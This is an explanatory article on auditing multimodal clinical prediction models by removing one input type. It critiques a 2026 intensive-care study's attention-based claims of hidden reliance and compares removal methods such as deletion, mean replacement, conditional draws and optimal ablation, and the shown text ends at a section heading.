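# Removing one type of input to find hidden reliance in clinical prediction models

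## Clinical models that combine several kinds of record

A clinical prediction model estimates something about a patient, such as the chance of dying in hospital, from the patient's record. Many recent models use several kinds of record at once (diagnoses, laboratory results, written notes, demographics), and one way to audit such a model is to remove one kind and see how the model's behaviour changes. The result can be puzzling. For example, when researchers delete the diagnoses from one patient's record, the model's predictions may stay the same while its attention, the internal weights that determine how much it uses each item in the record, moves to a laboratory result.

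Wang, Pavlick and Singh (2026), in *Handling and Interpreting Missing Modalities in Patient Clinical Trajectories*, report this pattern for one intensive care stay and interpret it as a sign of "hidden dependencies on other modalities". Whether that interpretation is correct depends on how such a model turns a record into a prediction and on what an attention weight measures.

### What the models predict

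Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe clinical prediction models as estimating the probability that a person has a condition now or will develop it later. Research on intensive care has settled on a few standard tasks. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017), in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, built a public benchmark around four of them: death in hospital, sudden deterioration, length of stay, and "phenotyping", which means identifying which of 25 conditions a patient has. Wang and colleagues use all of these except deterioration. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

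The usual score for yes-or-no outcomes is the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It considers every pair of patients in which one had the event and the other did not, and is the share of those pairs in which the model gave the higher probability to the patient who had it. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The best model that Wang and colleagues trained to predict death on one of their two databases scored 0.9223, so it ranked about 92 in every 100 pairs correctly. Their best score for the same task on the other database was 0.8409. Length of stay is a number of hours, so they measured the average error instead, and the smallest they obtained was about 63 hours.

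The ketoacidosis models of Fan and colleagues were right for more than 99.5% of cases, but the condition is so rare in their data that a model predicting no ketoacidosis for everyone would do about as well. The models' AUROCs, between 0.84 and 0.86, are more informative than their accuracy.

AUROC has limits that matter for an audit, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from an ovarian cancer model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, although the predictions would now be too low to recommend advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk. AUROC therefore does not measure calibration, which is whether the probabilities themselves are right. In a well-calibrated model, 10% of the patients who receive a predicted risk of 0.1 go on to have the event. AUROC also summarizes performance over a whole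 group of patients. Harutyunyan and colleagues looked at individual stays under a deterioration model that scored 0.91 and found a few patients for whom it did not predict a high probability of death even in their last hour. Nor does AUROC show which parts of the record produced the ranking. In the study by Wang and colleagues, two of the simpler models, with different designs, both scored exactly 0.9000 for death in hospital, but they may or may not have relied on the same inputs.

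### From a record to a sequence

A modality is one kind of input, such as laboratory results, radiology reports or demographics. Modalities come in different forms, and a neural network works only on numbers, so each modality first passes through an encoder, a smaller network that turns a piece of the record into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. In the models that Wang and colleagues built from hospital notes and images, a language model trained on clinical text encodes the notes, an image network encodes the chest X-rays, a recurrent network (one that works through a series step by step) encodes the hourly measurements, and a plain feed-forward network encodes the demographics. Each encoder outputs 256 numbers. Another layer then expands these to the length the main network expects, which is 4,096 for one of the networks they used.

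That main network is a transformer, the design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation and that now underlies most language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input. In a chatbot a token is usually a word or part of one, but here it is usually a clinical event, such as a blood test or drug order. Wang and colleagues adapted language models of three to eight billion parameters to accept embedded patient events in place of words.

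The model reads each patient's events in time order, with a special prediction marker after every event. At each marker it gives a new estimate based on the record so far, and the series of estimates over the stay is the prediction trajectory. When a removal test leaves "the prediction" unchanged, the whole trajectory stays the same or nearly the same. The model cannot look ahead, because each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Engineers call such a transformer causal, a term that refers to the direction of reading and implies nothing about cause and effect in the patient or about which input caused a prediction.

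### How attention works

Attention is the step by which one position in the sequence takes in information from others. Every token gives rise to three vectors, which the model computes from the token's current list of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token it may look at. The result is the attention score, a raw measure of how well the two match. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one, and the update is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Vaswani and colleagues write the operation for all tokens at once:

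Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values as rows, and d_k is the length of a key. Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Softmax replaces each score s with e^s, then divides each result by their total.

A made-up record has three tokens: a diagnosis, a laboratory result and the prediction marker that follows them. The keys have length 4, so √d_k is 2, and the model is updating the marker.

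| Token | Query · key | Score after dividing by 2 | e^score | Weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (3, 0) |
| Laboratory result | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (3, 1) |
| Prediction marker | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 2) |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and each weight is a token's share of that total. The first number of the output is 0.67 × 3 + 0.24 × 3 + 0.09 × 0 = 2.73, and the second is 0.67 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 + 0.09 × 2 = 0.42. The marker therefore receives (2.73, 0.42), and later parts of the network turn vectors like this into a risk estimate.

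Because the weights are shares, a token's weight can change while its score stays fixed. If the laboratory result matched the marker's query better, the diagnosis would lose weight even though its score would still be 2. The value vectors also matter. The diagnosis has nearly three times the weight of the laboratory result but adds nothing to the second number.

The model blocks attention to later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero.

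A real transformer repeats the attention operation many times. The original design stacked six layers, each with eight attention "heads" running in parallel, and each head had its own queries, keys and values. Each layer adds the information gathered through attention to the information already in the token, so after the first layer the token for a blood test may also carry information from an earlier diagnosis. The model therefore has a separate attention weight on the diagnosis for every head, layer and token that attends to it, and anyone who reports a single figure has chosen how to combine these weights or which ones to include.

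### Two public databases

Much of the published work on these models uses two collections of de-identified American hospital records. One of them, MIMIC-IV, comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) documents the current version, which spans 2008 to 2022 and holds 94,458 intensive care stays by 65,366 people. It includes laboratory results, drug orders, bedside measurements and billing codes, and researchers can link it to discharge summaries, radiology reports and chest X-rays. The X-rays cover only 2011 to 2016 and only patients who came in through the emergency department.

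Wang and colleagues drew five modalities from an early version of MIMIC-IV: hourly measurements, chest X-rays, discharge notes, radiology notes and demographics. In 86% of the stays, only one of the five was present. Modalities are often missing from the training data of such a model, so removing another one departs less from that data than it would for a model trained only on complete records.

The eICU Collaborative Research Database covers more hospitals in less detail. In *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018) describe 200,859 stays in 2014 and 2015 across 208 hospitals, all using a remote monitoring service run by Philips. The team deleted all free-text notes to protect privacy. Wang and colleagues took six modalities from the database: demographics, diagnoses, treatments, medications, laboratory results, and acute physiology scores, which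 measure how far basic body functions have strayed from normal. More than half of their eICU stays had all six. The puzzling case of the deleted diagnoses comes from this database.

Some data are missing from eICU for reasons unrelated to the patient. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2019) explain in *eICU Collaborative Research Database* that the archive received data only from units with the right software link. A stay can therefore lack laboratory results even though staff ran the tests.

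"Diagnosis" also means different things in the two collections. In eICU it is a list of active problems that clinicians pick from menus during the stay, each with a time stamp. In the first 24 hours, 86% of patients had at least one. In MIMIC-IV the coded diagnoses are billing records. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) note in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* that trained coders assign them after reviewing signed notes. A model meant to run at the bedside can therefore use codes from earlier admissions as medical history, but not codes for the present admission, because they do not exist yet.

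### Used, needed and legitimate

In a removal test, which machine learning researchers also call an ablation, the researcher takes out one modality, the target input, and leaves the non-target inputs in place. In the puzzle, the diagnoses are the target input, and the laboratory result that gains attention belongs to a non-target input.

Such a test is usually meant to find hidden reliance, meaning dependence on an input that accuracy figures do not reveal. Hidden reliance is not always bad. Few clinicians would object to a model that predicts death partly from a blood test of kidney function, even though its AUROC does not show that it uses the test. The worry is about shortcuts, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of real use.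 They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network learned to classify by location, so it did well on new pictures arranged the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved. In a clinical model, a shortcut is a pattern that holds in the training data, but either for the wrong reason or not in the places where the model will be used.

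An auditor who removes an input and checks whether the prediction changes may want to draw any of three conclusions, each of which requires different evidence.

A model used an input if the input's content affected the computation that produced the original prediction, made with the full record. It needed the input if the remaining inputs were not enough to produce the same prediction in a second run without it. A model can easily use an input without needing it. For example, suppose a simple program checks the problem list for kidney failure and reads a blood test only if the list is empty. For a patient with both on record, the program uses the diagnosis, and the blood test plays no part. If the diagnosis is deleted, the program reads the blood test and gives the same answer, so it did not need the diagnosis. A transformer is not built like this program, but an unchanged prediction alone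 cannot rule out that it behaves the same way for a given patient.

Published measures do not always distinguish how much a model uses an input from how much it needs that input. Fan and colleagues judge an explanation partly by how far the predicted probability falls when they remove the features that the explanation marks as important. An input with a good substitute among the remaining features would score close to zero on that measure, even if the model had used it heavily.

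Experiments on a model cannot settle on their own whether it should use an input, because that depends on what the model is for, where it will run and what information a clinician would have at that moment. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". Modalities are also often too coarse to judge as a whole. For MIMIC-IV, the "demographics" input used by Wang and colleagues contains eight items: age group, gender, ethnicity, language, marital status, insurance, admission type and admission location. Age and an emergency admission are reasonable grounds for expecting a worse outcome, but insurance is much harder to defend. All eight items share one embedding, so the attention weight on it cannot show which of them the model used.

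In the eICU case, the unchanged trajectory is evidence about whether the model needed the diagnoses, but only for one patient and one way of deleting them. The attention weights are offered as evidence about what the model used, and the larger weight comes from the second run, after the diagnoses had been deleted. Any reason to think the laboratory result is a poor basis for the prediction has to come from medicine and from the setting in which the model would be used.

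## The intensive care study that removed one modality at a time

Wang and colleagues set out to address missing data, not to look for shortcuts, in a paper that appeared in April 2026. Many hospital records lack at least one modality, and developers usually estimate the missing part, replace it with zeros or leave the patient out. Wang and colleagues proposed a way to train models that cope better with these gaps. They measured how well the models predicted, then deleted modalities from individual stays to see what changed inside the models. The paper presents three of these deletions. The one that removes the diagnoses is the last figure in the appendix, and they discuss it only in the caption.

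For each deletion, the authors compared two models. The first model's encoders went through contrastive pre-training, which pushes the embeddings of one patient's different modalities close together. The encoders of the second, the non-contrastive model, skipped that stage. In both models, the embeddings then go into a decoder, a language model that the authors fine-tuned on patient timelines. They tried six decoders, including two (BioMistral and Meditron) that other groups had already adapted to medicine. The authors proposed contrastive pre-training themselves, so they also used the deletions to demonstrate its benefits over the non-contrastive model.

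### How the test works

For the test, the authors first arranged each stay as a timeline of events. In eICU, they gave every laboratory result, diagnosis, treatment and drug its recorded time in minutes from admission, placed the demographics and acute physiology scores at minute zero, and sorted everything by time. In MIMIC-IV, they turned the hourly measurements into one event per hour and merged these with the X-rays and notes by time stamp. They put a prediction marker after each event, so a stay with 40 events gets 40 predictions.

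The deletion itself takes four steps:

1. Run the trained model on the full timeline of one stay, and keep its prediction at every marker along with its attention weights.
2. Delete every embedding that belongs to the target modality, for example all the radiology notes.
3. Run the same model on what remains, without retraining it.
4. Compare the two prediction trajectories and the two sets of attention weights.

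Training had hidden modalities from the decoders at random, so a gap in the record was not entirely new to them.

For the attention comparison, the authors used only the final layer of the decoder. For a timeline of N tokens, each attention head in that layer produces an N-by-N grid of weights. Each row represents a token the model is updating, and the columns represent the tokens used in that update. The authors averaged the grids across heads and plotted the result as a heat map. A vertical band in the map means that the model gives weight to the same earlier token when updating many later ones.

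Averaging across heads can hide a large change in one head, and using only the final layer leaves out the earlier layers where a prediction marker also takes in information from the record. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the heat map as showing which tokens the model "most heavily relies upon". Researchers disagree about whether attention weights can be interpreted this way.

### The three deletions

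| Modality removed | Contrastive model | Prediction of the non-contrastive model | Attention of the non-contrastive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology notes, one MIMIC-IV stay | No change in prediction or attention | Became wrong | Before the deletion, high on the first radiology note |
| Time series, one MIMIC-IV stay | No change in prediction or attention | Went from wrong to right | Moved to the demographics token |
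| Diagnoses, one eICU stay | No change in prediction or attention | Stayed the same | Rose on the second laboratory token, fell on demographics |

The radiology case is the easiest to interpret. The patient had come in with trauma and was on a breathing tube. According to the first radiology note, the tube was too low and should be pulled back two to three centimetres. The note also described a shadow at the base of the left lung that might be a partial collapse, inhaled material or bruising. After the authors deleted the radiology notes, the non-contrastive model's prediction became wrong. In the original run, the model had given that first note high attention throughout the stay, and the authors suggest that losing it "may be the causal basis for the new, incorrect prediction".

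The caution is appropriate. For this patient, the deletion shows that the model needed the radiology notes to reach its answer. But the authors removed all the radiology notes together, so the deletion does not show that the first note was the one that mattered. Removing only the first note would have tested that directly.

In the time-series case, the non-contrastive model was wrong with the full record and right once the hourly measurements were removed. A vertical band also appeared in the heat map over the demographics token, which now received most of the later markers' attention. Wang and colleagues call this "a new, potentially dangerous reliance on demographic information". They argue that the model had stopped tracking the patient's physiology and was instead using the risk typical of people with the same demographics, so its correct answer hid a bad reason. They warn that in a hospital,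 such a model could make confident predictions that are skewed by demographics and hide its uncertainty.

The deletion itself explains some of this. The time series supplied an event for each hour, so it probably made up a large part of the timeline, and once those tokens were gone, their attention weight had to go elsewhere. The time series also held most of the physiology, so without it the model could not follow hourly heart rates and blood pressures. The deletion does not explain why so much of the weight went to one token, or why that token was the demographics.

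In the diagnosis case, neither model's prediction changed. The non-contrastive model's attention to the second laboratory token rose and its attention to demographics fell. The authors concluded that it had "reached the correct conclusion based on hidden dependencies on other modalities". They are right that a model can reach the same prediction in a different way.

Inferring a hidden dependency from a different route is a weaker step. The authors inferred a hidden dependence on demographics when attention moved towards demographics, and they inferred hidden dependencies again when it moved away from demographics and towards a blood test. The demographics input in their eICU models contains only age, gender and ethnicity, and most clinicians would welcome a shift from those to a laboratory result. It is hard to say what change in the heat map could have counted against a hidden dependency.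 Only an unchanged map, like the contrastive model's, seems to count against one.

Each case is only a single stay, whereas the eICU data that the authors set aside for fine-tuning and testing held 58,538. They do not report how they chose the three stays, how many others they examined or how often the same pattern occurred. They also do not quantify any of the shifts in attention. The abstract describes divergent behaviour "across various patient stays", which is broader than this evidence. One stay can show that a pattern is possible, but not whether it is typical. The two MIMIC-IV stays are unusual in at least one respect, because they had more than one modality. Most stays in that dataset had only one, and deleting it would have left the model with no input.

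The authors acknowledge that "strictly causal interventions" on the patterns they observed were beyond the scope of the work. Deleting a modality is an intervention on the target input, but their conclusions about hidden dependence concern inputs they did not change, namely the demographics in one case and the laboratory result in the other. If they had altered the demographics after deleting the time series and the prediction had changed, they would have had much better evidence that the model was relying on the demographics.

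### What the demographics token held

In the MIMIC-IV models, the "demographics" token carries insurance and admission details as well as age, sex and ethnicity. The time-series case is alarming mainly because the word "demographics" suggests that a model was judging a patient by those last three. The published values for this patient describe a 68-year-old married white man who spoke English and had Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people. A physician had referred him, and his admission type was "surgical same day admission".

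That last item is informative about his prognosis. The official MIMIC documentation recommends using admission type to classify how urgent an admission was. A same-day surgical admission on a physician's referral normally means a planned operation, and intensive care patients are much less likely to die in hospital after planned surgery than after urgent surgery. In *Surgical Patients Admitted to Intensive Care*, Oliveira, Simões and colleagues (2026) studied 13,748 surgical patients in 16 Portuguese units and found in-hospital mortality of 8.2% after elective surgery and 24.6% after urgent surgery. The average age was about 63 in both groups, so age does not explain the gap.

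The urgent patients in Portugal were also much sicker on arrival by a standard severity score, so admission type is a rough indicator of severity. This complicates Wang and colleagues' concern that the model was "effectively treating demographics as a proxy for clinical severity". That is a serious fault if the proxy was ethnicity, but if it was admission type, the model was doing roughly what a doctor would do who knew the patient had come in for a scheduled operation but had no vital signs to go on.

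Insurance is more ambiguous. Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, note that patients with Medicare are often elderly, so a model can use insurance partly as a substitute for age. They counted admission features separately from demographic ones, and estimated how much their models used five protected attributes: age, ethnicity, gender, marital status and insurance. Age mattered most, and ethnicity and gender least, according to one family of methods. Wang and colleagues tested different models, which may still rely on ethnicity. But the results show that items grouped under "demographics" can differ greatly in how much they influence a prediction.

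The vertical band could therefore reflect a reasonable inference from a planned admission, heavy use of the patient's age, or the ethnic bias that the authors' warning brings to mind. The heat map cannot separate these possibilities because it uses one token for all eight items. It would have been more useful if the admission details had their own token.

### How well the models predicted

Attention patterns are more interesting in a model that has learned its task. How well the non-contrastive models did so differed greatly between the two databases. The table shows AUROC scores for predicting death in hospital. The first two rows are the static baselines, simpler models that receive each stay as a single summary instead of a timeline, and the other six are the decoders.

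| Model | MIMIC-IV, non-contrastive | MIMIC-IV, contrastive | eICU, non-contrastive | eICU, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 0.6703 | 0.4645 | 0.9000 | 0.9006 |
| Recurrent network | 0.5575 | 0.5760 | 0.9000 | 0.8960 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.6364 | 0.7500 | 0.9218 | 0.8949 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 0.5720 | 0.8409 | 0.9190 | 0.9053 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.5852 | 0.6913 | 0.9207 | 0.9116 |
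| Llama-3-8B | 0.6477 | 0.7841 | 0.9213 | 0.9082 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.2803 | 0.7652 | 0.9154 | 0.9089 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5985 | 0.6818 | 0.9223 | 0.9107 |

On MIMIC-IV, the non-contrastive decoders scored between 0.28 and 0.65, and the plain feed-forward network beat all six. At phenotyping, they scored between 0.47 and 0.54, which is close to chance and below both baselines. The paper's text states that the sequence models "universally outperformed" the baselines, but the results tables contradict this. The text also swaps two sets of figures, reporting length-of-stay results from eICU as phenotyping results from MIMIC-IV and vice versa.

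Other researchers have obtained far higher scores from MIMIC-IV. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026), a standard method based on decision trees reached 0.868 for predicting death in hospital, and a transformer reached 0.911. The five deep learning models that Meng and colleagues trained scored between 0.901 and 0.955. The gap is large enough to matter, although the scores are not strictly comparable, because these studies chose their patients and inputs differently and a dataset in which most stays have only one modality is harder to learn from.

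Phi-3-mini's score of 0.2803 is strange because it is much worse than guessing. Reversing all the model's rankings would have produced about 0.72, more than any other non-contrastive model achieved on the task. A very small test set could produce such a score, and the scores suggest that the test set was very small. AUROC is the share of pairs ranked correctly, with a tie counting as a half, so it is always a whole or half number divided by the number of pairs. All twelve decoder scores for death on MIMIC-IV match, to four decimal places, a whole or half number divided by 264. For example, 74/264 is 0.2803 and 222/264 is 0.8409.

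Such a match would be very unlikely if Wang and colleagues had used all 2,509 test stays they list for this task, which would form hundreds of thousands of pairs. More likely, they scored the decoders on far fewer stays. For instance, six deaths and 44 survivors make 264 pairs, and each death would then determine a sixth of the score. None of the four baseline scores fits the pattern, so Wang and colleagues may have scored the baselines and the decoders on different patients.

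The predicted probabilities were poor as well. The Brier skill score compares a model's probabilities with those from assigning every patient the average risk. A score of zero means the model does no better than this baseline, and a negative score means it does worse. All six non-contrastive decoders had negative scores on both MIMIC-IV tasks. On eICU, where the authors report the score only for death, the same six decoders scored between 0.33 and 0.37.

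This considerably weakens the evidence from the first two deletions. The non-contrastive model in them predicted badly, whichever decoder and task they come from. It is not very surprising that such a model switches between right and wrong answers when it loses a large part of its input. The heat maps may show how attention behaves in a model that has learned little, which is no guide to how it behaves in one that hospitals would consider using. The comparison with the steadier contrastive model is also weaker evidence than it looks. The contrastive decoders generally predicted better on MIMIC-IV, and a single stay cannot show whether aligned embeddings kept a prediction steady or the model was just better at predicting that case.

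The better phenotyping scores on MIMIC-IV, 0.71 to 0.74 for the contrastive decoders, also need some caution because Wang and colleagues included discharge notes in their inputs. *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (2026), which uses the same database and also predicts 25 phenotypes, excludes discharge summaries to avoid label leakage, in which an input contains the answer. The summaries state the phenotypes directly. Hospital staff write them at the end of a stay, so in a timeline model they should affect only the last predictions. For those predictions, deleting another modality would reveal little about how the model makes them, because the answer would still be in the record.

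The eICU case does not have the same weakness, because the change in attention occurred in a kind of model that predicted well. The non-contrastive decoders scored between 0.915 and 0.922 for death in that database, ahead of both baselines and every contrastive decoder. This makes the deletion of diagnoses the most interesting of the three cases.

It is also the least documented case. The appendix includes raw data for the two MIMIC-IV patients but not for this one, and the caption identifies the test that gained attention only as "the second lab token". That position may mean little, since several results from one blood sample can share a time stamp, and sorting by time does not settle their order. The identity of the test matters much more, because without it a clinician cannot tell whether the model had shifted to good or bad evidence. Lactate, for example, would be a sensible input to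 rely on when predicting death. It was among the 50 most important features in the best model that Meng and colleagues trained, but not in any of their weaker ones. A routine result that happened to be near the start of the timeline would be harder to justify.

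## Ways to remove an input and what each one measures

Wang and colleagues removed the diagnoses from the eICU stay by deleting their tokens. They could also have overwritten the diagnoses with zeros, substituted an average or another patient's diagnoses, or trained a new model without diagnoses. Researchers call all of these methods removal, but the methods can give very different results for the same patient. An unchanged prediction therefore means little unless the reader knows how the input was removed.

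### A worked example

Suppose a severity score adds two numbers, D for the diagnoses and L for the laboratory results. Both are standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all patients. Their correlation is 0.8, because patients with serious diagnoses usually have abnormal laboratory results. One patient has D = 2 and L = 2, which gives a score of 4.

An auditor can remove D by replacing it with its mean, 0. The score then falls from 4 to 2, so D seems to account for half of it. Alternatively, the auditor can replace D with its expected value for a patient whose L is 2. If the relationship is linear, that value is the correlation times L, or 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the score falls only to 3.6. The auditor could also fit a new score using L alone. The best linear prediction of D + L from L is 0.8L + L = 1.8L, which again gives 3.6.

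All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Replacing D with its mean shows how the existing formula responds to D when L stays fixed, which is mainly what an auditor looking for hidden reliance needs to know. The other two show how much of the score can be recovered from L, which a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to stop collecting D.

The gap can be even wider. Suppose the score were 2D and ignored L. The patient would still score 4. Replacing D with its mean would lower the score to 0, but replacing it with its expected value given L would lower it only to 3.2, a drop of one fifth, even though the score depends entirely on the diagnoses.

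*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a choice between being faithful to the model and being faithful to the data, and argues that the right choice depends on the application. I think that is correct, so auditors have to state their question before choosing a method.

### The removal operations

Many explanation methods that look unrelated all work by removing inputs, but they do so in different ways. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) lists several of these ways, including default values, random draws, conditional draws and separately trained models.

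**Deleting tokens** shows what the model predicts from a record without the deleted events, much as if a hospital system had failed to send one kind of data. However, most eICU patients have at least one diagnosis within a day, so deleting all diagnoses makes a patient resemble the minority who have none. Deletion also shortens the sequence. If the prediction markers that followed the deleted events disappear too, the auditor has to match the original and edited trajectories by time.

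**Zeros** can mean different things. In a standardised column a zero is the average, in a yes-or-no column it means "no", and as a raw blood sodium value it is impossible. Wang and colleagues used zeros to fill in missing laboratory records for eICU stays that had none, so in their data a zero could also mean that nobody had measured anything. An auditor has to know how the developers coded the training data to tell what replacing an input with zeros measures.

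Replacing an input with **the mean** is easier to interpret. It shows what the model would predict if this input were average and everything else stayed the same. This works well for D, but less well for inputs whose average is unusual or misleading. If a diagnosis is coded as 0 or 1 and 10% of patients have it, its mean is 0.1, a value that no patient has. High and low potassium are both dangerous, and replacing a patient's potassium with the mean describes a patient with normal potassium, not one whose potassium is unknown.

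**A learned "missing" token** is a vector that the model learns in training to represent an absent modality. Wang and colleagues learned one for each modality while pre-training their encoders. They also hid each available modality with a probability of 15%, so that training included these vectors even when records were complete. Inserting such a token shows what the model predicts given an explicit signal that the modality is absent. However, the vector can also encode what absence implied about patients in the training data, such as that they were too healthy to need the test.

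**A random draw from other patients** replaces D with a stranger's D. The auditor repeats this many times and averages the predictions. In the example the average is 2, the same as with the mean, because the score is linear. For a curved model the two can differ. The draw uses real values, so it avoids diagnoses of 0.1, but it can create impossible patients. Among patients with L = 2, D has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6 if the data follow a normal distribution. A D of −1 is unremarkable in the whole population, but more than four standard deviations too low for this patient. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots the same problem for a linear model with two correlated features, where some of the test points lie well outside the training data. A sum extrapolates predictably to such points, but a neural network may not. (Choosing the other patient by outcome instead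 of at random makes this a swap test, which changes the evidence rather than removing it.)

**A conditional draw** uses only values that are plausible given the remaining inputs. It measures how much the prediction depends on the part of D that L does not reveal. As the 2D score shows, it can make heavy reliance look small. It also needs a good model of which values are plausible, and such a model is hard to build for notes or X-rays. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which tested 80 combinations of removal and scoring methods, approximated conditional removal by training a surrogate to match the original model's predictions when some features were missing. The paper favours conditional removal because of its connection with information theory. In an audit, though, the surrogate is a second model that can make its own errors.

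**Retraining without the input** shows whether the input improves predictions beyond what the other inputs allow. It avoids strange replacement values, but it measures a property of the data and the training method, not of the model the hospital already has. In the example, it agrees with conditional removal because true severity is D + L, which the new score is trained to predict. If true severity were 2L and the original score were wrong, a model retrained on L would give this patient 4, while conditional removal from the old score would still give 3.6.

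### Inputs unlike the training data

An off-distribution input is unlike any in the model's training data. The model still produces a prediction for it, but the prediction may reflect arbitrary effects of training rather than anything learned from patient data.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an example from earlier work on language models. A developer trains a model to classify single words as positive or negative, then tests it by replacing the word with a mask token, a placeholder for hidden text. The training data for this task never included a lone mask token, so the model's output for it depends largely on the starting weights and training settings. Yet every importance score compares the original prediction with that output.

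They also measured how much the choice of replacement affects accuracy. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another and whether a film review is positive. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, applying five removal methods to the same tokens. Blocking attention to the tokens and replacing them with mask tokens reduced accuracy the least. Accuracy was up to 4.72 percentage points lower with deletion than with blocked attention, and up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens.

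Averaging over plausible replacement words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. This is surprising because realistic text should resemble the model's training data more than blanks do. One possible reason is that a plausible word can add misleading evidence, such as "dull" filling a gap in a positive review. If so, accuracy after removal depends on more than how much the input differs from the training data.

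Hase and colleagues proposed including inputs with randomly removed tokens in training. This made the models more robust by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between methods, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average. Hiding modalities during training, as Wang and colleagues did, is a similar precaution. Such training has to happen before the audit, however, and an outside auditor usually receives a finished model.

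Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, took a different approach, which they tested on the internal parts of language models. They separate two effects of a replacement. Deletion is the loss of the original information. Spoofing is the addition of false information, which makes the model treat the case as a different one or gives it a contradictory combination. To limit spoofing, they replace a part's value with the constant a* that keeps the model's outputs closest to the originals on average:

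a* = the value of a that minimises E[loss(M(X, a), M(X))]

M(X) is the original output for an input X, M(X, a) is the output with the chosen part set to a, and E is the average over inputs. Any replacement that does not depend on X removes all of that part's information about X, so any damage beyond what the best constant causes must come from spoofing.

GPT-2, a small language model, was given a task where it had to complete a sentence with the right name. For the median part of the model, the best constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 17.7% as much as random draws and 33.0% as much as the mean. Most of the apparent importance under the usual methods therefore came from the replacement values. Optimal ablation does not resolve the D + L example, though. If the loss is squared error, the best constant for D is its mean, so the score still falls to 2. The method limits false information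 but does not use the information L contains about D.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that an image model correctly classifies as containing a tumour. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. They measure this "missingness bias" by comparing how often a model predicts each class before and after randomly removing parts of the input.

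One study compared several remedies for the bias that removing inputs can introduce, using eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and tables. Training on inputs with parts removed worked best on the brain scans, while changing the replacement value gave inconsistent results. Using the built-in support for missing values in XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree program, made the bias worse on two of the three tabular datasets.

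Their remedy leaves the model unchanged and applies a small linear correction to its outputs. It often matched or beat retraining. They fit the correction so that predictions after removal match the original predictions. This is reasonable for someone who wants steadier explanations, but it could hide part of the change from an auditor who wants to know whether removal changes the prediction.

### When absence carries information

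Even if a model handles missing data well, removing an input in an experiment differs from how data go missing in a hospital, often because a clinician decided not to collect them.

In *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness*, Liang, Pan and Xiong (2025) found that MIMIC-IV patients with more types of data on record had higher rates of readmission and later intensive care. Clinicians tend to order more tests and write more notes for sicker patients. In the paper's causal diagram, a patient's underlying health affects what clinicians choose to record, what the record contains and the outcome. The choice of what to record can also affect the outcome directly, for example when a scan leads to treatment.

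One model uses the pattern of missing modalities as an input. For predicting later intensive care in MIMIC-IV, its area under the curve was 0.9824, compared with 0.8687 for the best baseline. For predicting death in eICU, the gain was much smaller, from 0.9334 to 0.9380. The model has several other new components, so the pattern does not explain all of the improvement, but in separate tests the parts that account for missingness contributed most.

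Removal tests are harder to interpret when the absence of a result is itself informative. Suppose an auditor deletes a patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The patient is as sick as before, and a clinician did order the ECG, but the model now receives a record that looks as if nobody had. Its prediction can change because the result is gone, because the gap falsely suggests that the ECG seemed unnecessary, or both.

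The two effects can also cancel. For example, a model might add 0.5 to a patient's log-odds of death when an ECG exists and subtract 0.5 when the result is normal. Deleting a normal ECG would then leave the prediction unchanged, even though the model had used both the result and the decision to order the test. An auditor could separate the two effects by keeping the signal that an ECG exists and replacing only its contents.

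Hiding modalities at random in training does not fully solve this problem. It adds gaps unrelated to the patient's health, but the real gaps remain in the data, so the model's response to a missing modality reflects both kinds.

### A test with radiology reports and ECGs

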